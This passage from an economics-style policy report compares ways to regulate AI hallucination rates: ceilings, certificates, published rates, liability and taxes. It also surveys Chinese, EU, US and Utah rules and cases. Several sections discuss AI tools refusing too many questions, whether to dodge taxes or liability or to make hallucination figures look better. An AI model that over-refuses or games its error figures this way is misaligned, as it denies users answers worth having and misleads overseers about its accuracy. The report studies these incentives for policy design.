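A ceiling can also become useless because accuracy gets cheaper. In the two-domain example, reaching a hallucination rate of H% cost 90/H dollars a month. If that cost fell to 22.5/H dollars, vendors of legal tools would choose a rate of 3.06% without regulation, so a 3% ceiling would hardly affect them, but the best rate would have fallen to 1.5%. The table assumes the cost halves every year and shows the savings per customer compared with no ceiling.

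| Year | Cost of reaching H% | Legal rate without a ceiling | Best legal rate | Monthly saving from a fixed 3% ceiling | Monthly saving from the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90/H | 6.1% | 3.0% | $15.90 | $15.90 |
| 1 | 45/H | 4.3% | 2.1% | $8.70 | $11.30 |
| 2 | 22.5/H | 3.06% | 1.5% | $0.50 | $8.00 |
| 3 | 11.25/H | 2.2% | 1.1% | $0 | $5.60 |

Even a ceiling that kept up would save less each year, because vendors would improve their tools anyway. The 10% ceiling for brainstorming would have no effect by the second year, when the market's hallucination rate falls to 9.7%.

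The halving is an assumption, but hallucination rates can drop quickly. On OpenAI's test, a 10% ceiling would have banned GPT-5.6 Sol but left the newer GPT-6 Astra unaffected.

Tests go out of date as well. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and that an estimated 3% of the test's own questions or answers are faulty. At that point, a regulator can hardly use the test to distinguish a good tool from an excellent one. Switching to a harder test such as HalluHard can bring measured hallucination rates back up to 30%, so the regulator would have to change the legal limit along with the test.

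An indexed ceiling would tighten automatically as technology improved. Lu mentions that Kellogg's ideal fuel economy standard follows improvements in car technology and the price of gasoline. It's less obvious what a hallucination ceiling should follow. In the example, the best legal rate is 49% of the rate vendors would choose on their own, whatever accuracy costs, so a regulator might set the ceiling at 49% of the market rate. This works the first time, when 49% of 6.1% gives 3%. But that ceiling lowers the market rate to 3%, so at the next review the rule would give about 1.5%, even if technology hadn't improved. At 1.5%, the extra cost of accuracy would cancel out the ceiling's entire benefit. Vendors would also have a reason to hold back improvements, since each one would tighten the next limit.

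The regulator could avoid both problems by announcing a schedule in advance. Cutting the ceiling by 29% a year would match the best rates in the table. But if costs didn't fall as expected, the ceiling would reach 1.5% after two years and do no good. After three years, it would be worse than having no ceiling.

A regulator that reviews the ceiling periodically can take actual costs into account, for instance by comparing the prices of tools that are otherwise alike. At the original costs, a legal tool with a 2% hallucination rate costs $15 a month more than one with a 3% rate, and the improvement is worth $10, so the regulator shouldn't lower the ceiling to 2%. Once the cost falls to 22.5/H, the 2% tool costs only $3.75 more, and the regulator should tighten the ceiling. Real tools differ in many other ways, which makes this comparison difficult.

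Vendors would need warning before each change, because a tool designed to meet one limit may take months to improve. If the regulator gave them a year, the ceiling would always lag a year behind the technology. With the costs in the table, the loss from this delay would never exceed $2.60 a month per customer, whereas the loss from a ceiling that stayed at 3% would reach $7.50 by the second year.

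## Would certification, disclosure or liability work better?

To set a ceiling and keep it up to date, a regulator has to know how much it costs to make tools more accurate, what accuracy is worth in each domain and how often each tool hallucinates. The alternatives require less information. With a certificate or a published hallucination rate, the regulator needs a good test but can let buyers decide how much accuracy is worth to them. Under liability, a court can make someone pay for the harm an error caused without knowing the tool's hallucination rate.

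### Certificates

A certificate is a mark that a vendor may display if its tool passes a test. Unlike a ceiling, it doesn't stop anyone from selling a tool that failed, so a badly chosen limit does less harm. If the regulator picks 3% when 5% would have been better, a ceiling takes a tool that hallucinates 5% of the time off the market, but under certification lawyers can still buy it without the mark.

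In Buehler and Schuett's model, both profits and welfare would rise if the two firms could commit to higher quality. A minimum standard forces them to raise quality but may deter one of them from entering. Certification discourages entry less because it leaves each firm free to choose its quality, and it may even make the products more different and raise profits.

Certification works better than a minimum quality standard when few consumers can judge quality for themselves, because the mark is then valuable enough that a firm will meet a demanding standard to get it. When most consumers can see quality, the mark presumably adds little to what a firm can charge, and a minimum standard looks more attractive as long as both firms stay in the market. Certification is also a poor remedy for Ronnen's problem of weak price competition, because it widens the gap between products, which lets firms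 charge more.

How well certification works depends largely on who sets the pass mark. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who choose their own test and reveal the result only if they like it. When a seller reveals nothing, buyers can't tell whether the product failed or the test gave no clear result. Sellers then tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy.

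For example, suppose that the quality of AI tools is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that vendors don't know their own tool's quality in advance, and that half of all tests give no usable result. Vendors will choose a pass mark of 0.41, which is also what buyers think an uncertified tool is worth. A tool that scores 0.42 is hardly better than the average uncertified tool, but it gets the same certificate as the best tools, so buyers value it at 0.71. Prices would match quality most closely with a pass mark of 0.62.

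A regulator could improve the market just by requiring a stricter pass mark. DeMarzo and colleagues find that when testing is costly, a stricter mark also reduces the number of sellers who pay for a test. A private certifier with a monopoly would set a stricter mark than sellers would, but its fee would deter some of them from testing.

### When customers don't understand the certificate

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) are less optimistic about certificates in *AI as a Credence Good*. They describe two AI firms that each choose between an unreliable model and a reliable one that is slower and costs more to develop and run. A firm with a reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, but only some users understand it. The others notice the price and the slower answers, but not the reliability.

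In the report's first example, the careful legal tool was worth $100 a month more to each customer and cost its vendor $60 more. Suppose it is also slower, which costs each customer $10 a month in lost time. Each switch to the careful tool still creates $30 of value a month. But if only half of lawyers understand the certificate, lawyers on average value the careful tool at only 0.5 × $100 − $10 = $40 more, which is less than the extra $60 it costs the vendor.

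Suppose two vendors both sell careless tools, and brand loyalty lets each earn $20 a month per lawyer in the market. A vendor that switched to the careful tool would earn only $13.90, even before paying to develop it, so neither switches. If one did, the switch would create about $12 of value per lawyer, minus the development cost. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap".

The certificate fails here although it is completely truthful. If nine tenths of lawyers understood it, the vendor that switched would earn $27.20, and switching would pay as long as development cost less than $7.20 per lawyer. (In the full model, a vendor can also spend money to make its certificate more widely understood.)

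This seems to contradict Buehler and Schuett, who find that certificates work best when few buyers are informed, but the two papers mean different things by "uninformed". Buehler and Schuett's uninformed buyers can't judge the product, while Zhang and colleagues' can't understand the certificate. A tenant who knows nothing about AI could use a simple pass mark but would get little from a forty-page evaluation report.

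A minimum standard doesn't require users to understand anything. It would make both vendors sell the careful tool, and each lawyer would be $30 a month better off. If development cost each vendor $10 per lawyer, the total gain would be $10. Both vendors' profits would halve, so neither is likely to ask for such a rule.

Zhang and colleagues call minimum standards direct but blunt because a standard removes the careless tool for everybody, including people who were right to choose it. If the careful tool is worth only $20 a month more to someone who uses it for brainstorming, making that person switch destroys $50 of value a month. Zhang and colleagues therefore want standards to vary by use where possible. Their model has only two quality levels, so it can help decide whether a domain needs a standard but not whether the limit should be 3% or 5%.

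### Would vendors publish their own error rates?

A regulator could instead publish each tool's hallucination rate and let buyers draw their own conclusions. Vendors often have little reason to publish it themselves. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, show that if customers think a product is more reliable than it is, a seller who corrects them has to lower the price or promise more compensation. In their model, competing firms never profit from advertising that makes customers' beliefs more accurate, but may profit from misleading them. They mention that fridge and freezer manufacturers generally didn't tell buyers what their products cost to run, although the manufacturers knew or could easily have found out.

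The model leaves out reputation and the legal penalties for false advertising, both of which would make firms more honest. AI developers publish some hallucination rates, but each chooses its own test. For the figures to be comparable, the law would have to require it or an independent tester would have to produce them.

### What people do with accuracy figures

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested how people use such information. They recruited 330 people online and had each make 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten each on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, loan applications, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems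 were bad, and nobody told the participants how many.

Participants earned a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They saw a new set of ten systems after every decision, so they couldn't find a good one and keep choosing it.

Three of the six main groups, each with 50 people, saw only the systems' names. The other three also saw an accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, much as a real AI model can do well on a test and badly in use. People could therefore rule out any system with a low score, but a high score only made a system more likely to be good.

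The second and third columns of the table follow from the systems' accuracy. The last two columns show what happened when people could see the scores.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a high-scoring system is right | Extra right answers per ten decisions | Fall in the odds of delegating to a bad system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 | 91% |
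| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 | 60% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) | 55% |

The scores helped people choose better systems but did not significantly change how often they delegated. When nine systems were bad, even a high-scoring one did worse than a coin toss, so people should have stopped delegating, but many kept doing it. People who saw only names didn't learn much from experience. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

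Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw a rating of each system's training data that identified the good one with certainty. They got about three more right answers per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned almost a fifth less than they would have by always delegating, which implies that they got only about half of the remaining decisions right.

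These people knew the difference between good and bad systems, since they almost always picked the good one when they delegated. They seem to have overrated their own ability or wanted to decide for themselves. Even if a label raised awareness (ρ) to 1, many people might still not use a tool that would help them.

However, the experiment doesn't show that a label would raise ρ that far. Every system was free, so even someone who cared little about accuracy had a reason to choose the better one. But lawyers who see published hallucination rates have to decide whether three percentage points are worth another $15 a month. The gap between 90% and 15% is also much harder to ignore than the gap between a 3% and a 6% hallucination rate.

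Even a partial improvement in awareness could be valuable. Suppose that, in the earlier legal example, where the market settled at a hallucination rate of 6.1%, published rates raise lawyers' awareness from 0.3 to 0.6. Vendors would then voluntarily cut the rate to 4.3%, which would save $11.80 a month per customer. The ideal ceiling saves $15.90, but to set it the regulator has to know vendors' costs and the harm that errors do, whereas to publish the rates it only has to measure them. However, lawyers may ignore the label, and then it would save nothing.

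### Making vendors pay for errors

Liability can correct the effects of buyers' mistakes without changing what buyers believe. In 1977 Michael Spence modelled a market in which buyers misjudge how often a product fails, and Scheffman and Appelbaum built on that model. Suppose buyers can't observe reliability at all, and sellers must pay fixed compensation for each failure. Competing sellers then improve the product until preventing one more failure costs as much as the compensation. If the compensation covers the whole loss, products become as reliable as well-informed buyers would want.

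Sellers could offer this compensation voluntarily, as a warranty, but overconfident buyers won't pay for it, except perhaps those who strongly dislike risk. If a product fails 10% of the time and buyers think it fails 5% of the time, a promise of $100 per failure costs the seller $10 on average but seems worth only $5 to buyers. The law would therefore have to require the compensation.

In the legal example, each percentage point of hallucinations costs the lawyer $8 and other people $2. If vendors had to pay for all of this harm, they would choose a hallucination rate of 3%, which is also the best ceiling. A regulator would not need to know what accuracy costs vendors or how aware lawyers are of hallucinations.

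But courts can order compensation only for harm that somebody discovers and traces to the tool. If vendors pay for half of the harm, the rate is 3.8%. If they pay for a tenth, the rate is 5.3%, not much better than the 6.1% without liability. Liability is therefore weak for credence goods such as legal advice, because a client who never learns that a bad argument lost the case won't sue.

Zhang and colleagues recommend liability where undetected errors are costly and traceable and users are bad at checking. These conditions may seldom occur together, because errors that users can't recognise are usually hard to trace. When they do, liability can end the quality trap. If the vendor of a careless tool had to pay $40 of the extra $100 in harm, supplying the careful tool would cost only $20 more, instead of $60. A vendor that switched would then earn $27.20, the same as when nine tenths of lawyers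 understood the certificate.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports some experimental support for liability. Customers had a problem that only an expert could diagnose, and the expert, a person or a language model, could sell them a cheap treatment that might not work. The market became more efficient when experts were liable, meaning they had to solve the problem, but not when customers could verify which treatment they had received. When language models played both roles and experts weren't liable, no transaction succeeded. Unlike real vendors, though, the experts in this experiment could not evade liability.

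Strict liability, under which the vendor pays whether or not it was careless, may also work badly when vendors have a lot of market power. *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) studies buyers who underestimate their losses from defective products. Strict liability is ideal if sellers have no market power, but if they have enough, it is better to use a negligence rule, under which a seller pays only if it took too little care. A powerful seller already charges too much and sells too little, and strict liability adds the cost of compensation to the price. Under negligence, buyers bear the remaining losses, and they buy more because they underestimate those losses. If sellers have even more market power, having no liability may be best.

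Zhang and colleagues also warn that heavy liability could keep useful products off the market, deter new firms and lead models to refuse too many questions. They suggest combining liability with certification, so that vendors who pass an audit face less liability. This would reward vendors for getting certified even if customers don't understand the certificate.

### Should the developer or the professional pay?

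When a lawyer relies on a hallucination and a client suffers, a court could hold either the lawyer or the AI developer responsible. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares the two approaches. In its model, a professional gets advice from an AI tool, may pay to check it, and then chooses between a safe option and a risky one.

Suppose a lawyer is deciding whether to settle a case or go to trial. De Chiara and colleagues use the following numbers for a graph, in arbitrary units. A trial gains 4 compared with settling, but there is a 30% chance that the case is weak. Going to trial with a weak case costs the client 20 and damages the lawyer's reputation by 4. The tool's advice is correct unless it hallucinates, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

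The table shows the tool's total benefit to everyone involved, minus the harm to the client and the developer's spending on accuracy.

| Initial hallucination rate | Does a liable lawyer check? | Benefit if the lawyer is liable | Benefit if the developer is liable | Hallucination rate after a liable developer invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.23 | 52% |
| 50% | Yes | 1.12 | 0.99 | 37% |
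| 20% | Yes | 2.04 | 2.19 | 11% |
| 10% | No | 2.36 | 2.60 | 2% |

If the lawyer is liable, the lawyer checks the advice whenever checking is worthwhile and goes to trial only when the risk is justified. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because customers can't see how much it has spent and so it can't charge them for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy because better advice means fewer claims. But the lawyer then goes to trial on any favourable advice without checking it, since the developer will pay if it is wrong.

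Making the lawyer liable can therefore be better only if the lawyer then checks the tool's output. When the tool hallucinates often, these checks prevent more harm than the developer's investment would. As tools improve, the checks find fewer errors, and in this example making the developer liable becomes better once the initial hallucination rate falls below about 35%. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, but De Chiara and colleagues show that the developer should always be liable if the technology is accurate enough. A liability rule, like a ceiling, may need revising as AI improves.

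Developer liability can make professionals too cautious rather than reckless. A lawyer with a reputation to protect may foresee that they won't bother to check the tool's output if the developer pays for its errors. If the tool isn't accurate enough to trust unchecked, the lawyer may then settle cases that should have gone to trial. Improvements in lawyers' ability to catch hallucinations can also backfire, because the developer then expects fewer claims and may invest too little in accuracy.

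One compromise is to make the developer pay only if the lawyer checked the advice. De Chiara and colleagues find that lawyers would then check too much, sometimes just to shift liability to the developer. Once the tool was accurate enough that lawyers stopped checking, the developer would again have no reason to invest. Courts would also need proof that the lawyer had checked, and perhaps of what the check had found. Splitting the damages is simpler, but it gives each side only part of the incentive it should have.

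The dilemma disappears if customers can see how accurate the tool is. The developer can then charge for accuracy, and making the lawyer liable leads both to make the best choices. A trustworthy public test could therefore do more good alongside liability than by itself. This result assumes that lawyers judge the risks correctly once they know the hallucination rate, which Lu doubts.

The case for liability also depends on whether the liable party can pay. A start-up with $50,000 that sells medical advice can't lose more than $50,000, however many patients it harms. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that this could create a need for rules that apply before any harm occurs, and a ceiling is one such rule.

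### A tax on errors

To set a tax like the $7.60 charge in the legal example, the regulator must estimate the harm that buyers ignore. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax set below the external cost leaves part of the harm unpriced.

A tax based on test results would avoid the need to track misinformation. Lu thinks market-based instruments may be impractical because such tracking is difficult. Testing errors would also be less serious under a tax than under a ceiling. Suppose a tool with a true hallucination rate of 2.9% scores 3.2%. A 3% ceiling would ban it, while the tax would cost its vendor an extra $2.28 a month per customer. If the errors are random, overpayments and underpayments should roughly cancel out over many tests.

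But a vendor can avoid the tax by having its model refuse to answer. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that reported reductions in hallucinations often just reflect more refusals. Training a model to decline obscure questions can also make it avoid questions about well-known facts. The paper recommends that developers show how useful a model is at each error rate, and count a new method as progress only if it makes the model more useful at the same error rate.

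Some refusals are desirable, but liability can cause too many. If a right answer is worth $1 to the user and a wrong one does $4 of harm, a tool should answer whenever the chance of an error is below 20%. But suppose the vendor earns only 20 cents from a right answer and must pay $4 in damages for a wrong one. Its tool will then answer only when the chance of an error is below about 5%, and users will lose many answers worth having. The regulator could reduce this problem by limiting refusals, as it might under a ceiling, or by giving vendors a tax credit for useful answers.

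*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also discusses taxing AI companies simply to raise money. A flat levy on legal AI tools, for instance, could pay for court staff to check citations. Nobody would have to measure hallucination rates, but vendors would have no new reason to reduce them.

### Matching the instrument to the problem

Several of these problems can occur in the same domain, so a regulator may need more than one instrument.

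| Problem | Best-suited instrument | What the authority must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can't tell careful tools from careless ones | A simple certificate or published rate | Each tool's hallucination rate and, for a certificate, a sensible pass mark | Has little effect if few buyers understand it |
| Buyers know the rate but underrate the harm | Vendor liability if errors come to light, otherwise a ceiling | For liability, the harm in each case; for a ceiling, average harm, vendors' costs and hallucination rates | Courts miss undiscovered errors; a ceiling may be too strict or too lax |
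| A vendor keeps quality low to avoid a price war | A mild ceiling | Both vendors' costs and hallucination rates | The weaker vendor may leave the market |
| Errors harm people other than the buyer | Liability if the harm is traceable, otherwise a tax on the tested rate | For liability, the harm in each case; for a tax, average external harm and hallucination rates | Vendors may refuse too many questions |
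| Professionals don't check a tool that often hallucinates | Liability for the professional | Whether checking is worth its cost | Developers won't invest in accuracy that customers can't see |
| Vendors couldn't pay for the harm they cause | A ceiling | Average harm, vendors' costs and hallucination rates | Small vendors may be unable to comply |

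## Which existing rules limit AI errors?

China has come closest to setting a numerical ceiling on bad answers, but its standard applies mostly to prohibited content rather than factual errors. European and American authorities address factual errors mainly through duties of care, supervision and lawsuits. If they use error rates, they set them for one product at a time.

### China's 90% pass rate

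The Chinese test began with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the standards committee SAC/TC260. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document supports the security assessment in China's interim rules on generative AI. A national standard based on it, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

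A catalogue entry lists the standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, as recommended, not mandatory. But it is partly meant to support the registration of services that could sway public opinion, so the developer of a popular chatbot would find it hard to ignore. The Georgetown University institute that translated the standard considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

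The test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers 31 listed risks and is updated at least once a month. Assessors put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and read the answers. They also use software, such as keyword filters, to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Eight of the risks concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. Most of the others are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright, or violations of individual rights, such as defamation. "False and harmful information" counts against any service. Answers that are "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception" count only against services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial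 information. For those services, an answer also fails if it can't help the user, even if it contains no gross error.

The standard therefore treats domains differently, as Lu proposes, but the difference is small. Only 20 of the question bank's 2,000 questions, or 1%, must be about gross inaccuracy. A medical chatbot could get all 20 wrong, lose one percentage point and still pass if its other answers were acceptable. Because the standard judges accuracy partly by "mainstream perception", a true but unpopular answer might fail.

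Ordinary mistakes don't count. Providers must use "technical measures" to reduce them, and assessors check that the technical plans include such measures, but not whether the measures work.

The limits on refusals are a more useful template for a hallucination ceiling. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse and 300 from a bank of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject. A specialised model may leave out subjects unrelated to its field, but it must then refuse questions about them.

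The Chinese standard is a working example of a joint limit on bad answers and refusals. A regulator could adapt it to legal tools by filling the second question bank with ordinary legal questions. The regulator would also have to change what the assessors test, because the standard measures the model's raw output, so paying people to correct the answers would not improve a vendor's results.

### Europe's "appropriate" accuracy

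Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must state that level, and the metric behind it, in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure, and a single one would be hard to choose because the high-risk list ranges from software that marks students' work to software that helps assess asylum applications. Legislators left the details to technical standards.

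The list also includes tools that help judges research the law, but generally not similar tools for lawyers, although lawyers too have cited invented cases in court filings. Li and colleagues criticise the Act for enforcing accuracy in areas where institutions already supervise the work, such as policing and education, but not when people ask chatbots for consumer advice or health information.

No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into other products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the technical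 standards before the duties began. But those standards may specify how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum level.

Data protection law already applies to AI errors. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate, and people can demand corrections. The privacy group noyb relied on the accuracy requirement in 2025 when it complained that ChatGPT had falsely claimed a Norwegian man murdered his children.

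The principle protects people from false statements about themselves, so it doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong dose or a lawyer who gets an invented case. It also relies on there being a record to correct, but Li and colleagues point out that a language model generates each answer afresh and may not repeat it. In an earlier complaint, about a wrong date of birth, noyb said OpenAI had told the person that it could block the information but not correct it.

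Regulators have responded with advice about methods. *Accuracy paradox* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2026) describes Swedish guidance that recommends connecting models to reliable sources, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output. In a 2024 consultation, Britain's data protection authority linked the accuracy a tool needs to its purpose. It suggested that a tool that helps game designers invent storylines may not need to be accurate, whereas one that summarises customers' complaints does. This resembles having separate ceilings for brainstorming and law, but the authority set no numbers. A maximum error rate would suit data protection poorly because each person has a right to accurate data, so the Norwegian man's complaint would be just as strong if ChatGPT described everyone else correctly.

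### An advertised hallucination rate in Texas

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which the state called "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company agreed either to disclose clearly what its figures mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had done nothing wrong and had stated its rate accurately.

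The settlement sets no limit. Pieces may sell software with any hallucination rate, as long as it doesn't mislead customers about it.

An auditor would have trouble confirming a rate that low. By the reasoning used earlier for 1 in 1,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the claim was true. Pieces had produced enough summaries for such an audit, more than 5.4 million according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But at the earlier estimate of $25 in expert time per check, the audit would cost $7.5 million.

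A rule against false advertising also applies only to companies that advertise. Texas could challenge Pieces's hallucination rate only because the company had published one.

### How the FDA judges medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers error rates, but it judges each device by its own intended use. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. Under targets fixed before the trial, the software had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report that it detected 87.2% and correctly cleared 90.7%.

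Having two targets makes sense because a missed case can lead to blindness, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment. A single hallucination rate would add the two errors together. The trial also reported how often the software gave a result, about 96% of the time, which serves the same purpose as a limit on abstentions.

These numbers don't apply to other devices. The FDA's rule for later retinal software lists the statistics that a maker must provide, but sets no pass mark. Makers of many other devices only have to show that their device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. The regulator then doesn't have to choose a number, but the comparison doesn't automatically become stricter as technology improves.

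The FDA also regulates products that change after approval. Since late 2022, US law has let the agency approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker can then update its software as the plan describes without filing a new application each time.

A chatbot would be hard to regulate in the same way. IDx-DR answers one question with a small set of possible results, so researchers can compare every result with an expert diagnosis. A chatbot can receive any medical question and answer it in countless ways. The FDA's authority also depends on how the maker intends the product to be used, so a general chatbot doesn't become a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms. Some software for health professionals is also exempt, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

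### Utah supervises an AI prescriber in stages

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Physician review decreases in stages, somewhat like the supervision of a junior doctor. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

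If 3% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong and the physician notices every error, the physician will stop about three bad prescriptions in the first stage and find about 12 more in the second, after the patients have received them. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, and if the first 500 contain none, that it is below 0.6%. The reviews therefore produce much of the evidence that a ceiling would require, using real patients rather than test questions.

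Physicians don't notice every error, as the Pakistani trial showed. A reviewer may not look closely at a prescription after approving 99 good ones in a row.

Utah combines supervision with liability in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes certain rules for the company Nolla for 12 months. In return, Nolla must follow its safety plan, and its terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output.

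An earlier Utah pilot lets AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Each class is in effect a separate domain, because a good record in one class doesn't exempt the AI from physician checks in another.

Some doctors object to this arrangement. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state's AI office about the Doctronic pilot, complaining among other things that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which defended the safeguards. The dispute is partly about who should judge a medical AI, the people who license doctors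 or an office set up to encourage new technology.

### Who pays for a wrong answer?

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for the harm that a defect causes, even if they weren't careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by a medical AI may therefore have a claim under the directive, but a business that loses money because an AI invented a court case does not.

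Even the patient's claim is uncertain, because under the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice counts as a software defect or as information.

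A legal ceiling could make such claims easier to win. Under the directive, courts can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. An injured patient could then point to the tool's failed test instead of explaining what went wrong inside the model.

Two early North American decisions depended on whether the company had been careful enough. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal saw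 no reason why the passenger should have known which page to trust.

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in Georgia. A journalist had received ChatGPT output that falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling money. The court rejected his claim partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the story. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been careless.

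Neither the Air Canada decision nor the OpenAI decision depended on a hallucination rate. Air Canada had to pay because of a single wrong answer. Warnings to users helped OpenAI, but they would probably help an airline less when it describes its own fares. Both decisions come from lower tribunals, so other courts don't have to follow them.

### How regulators already divide up AI

| Rule | What it covers | Who applies it | Main method | Numerical limit |
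|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Public generative AI services | Providers, assessors and regulators | Tests on sampled answers | At least 90% free of listed risks; at most 5% wrongful refusals |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Providers and national authorities | Declared accuracy and technical standards | None |
| GDPR | Statements about identifiable people | Data protection authorities and courts | Reasonable precautions and corrections | None |
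| Texas consumer law | Advertised accuracy | Attorney general | Disclosure or an audit | None |
| FDA rules | Medical devices | FDA | Evidence for each intended use | Targets for individual devices |
| Utah's acne pilot | One company's prescriptions | State AI office and licensing division | Staged review by physicians | Review stages at 100 and 500 patients |
| Liability law | Harm from particular errors | Courts | Compensation | None |

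Medical regulators have developed ways to supervise AI without setting a single error rate for the whole field. In law, courts and professional bodies mostly regulate lawyers rather than their tools. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. Ordinary brainstorming has no regulator of its own, but general rules on advertising and personal data apply.

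Authorities set numerical limits on AI output where an assessor can sort answers into a few categories, such as diseased or healthy, prohibited or permitted. Where AI gives open-ended advice, they rely more on human review or on compensation afterwards.

Existing rules also use much narrower categories than "law" or "medicine". The FDA's rules depend on each device's intended use, Utah's on the class of drug, and the AI Act's partly on whether the user is a judge. A single ceiling for all medical advice would ignore these distinctions, applying the same 3% limit to a chatbot that recommends acne cream and one that calculates chemotherapy doses.
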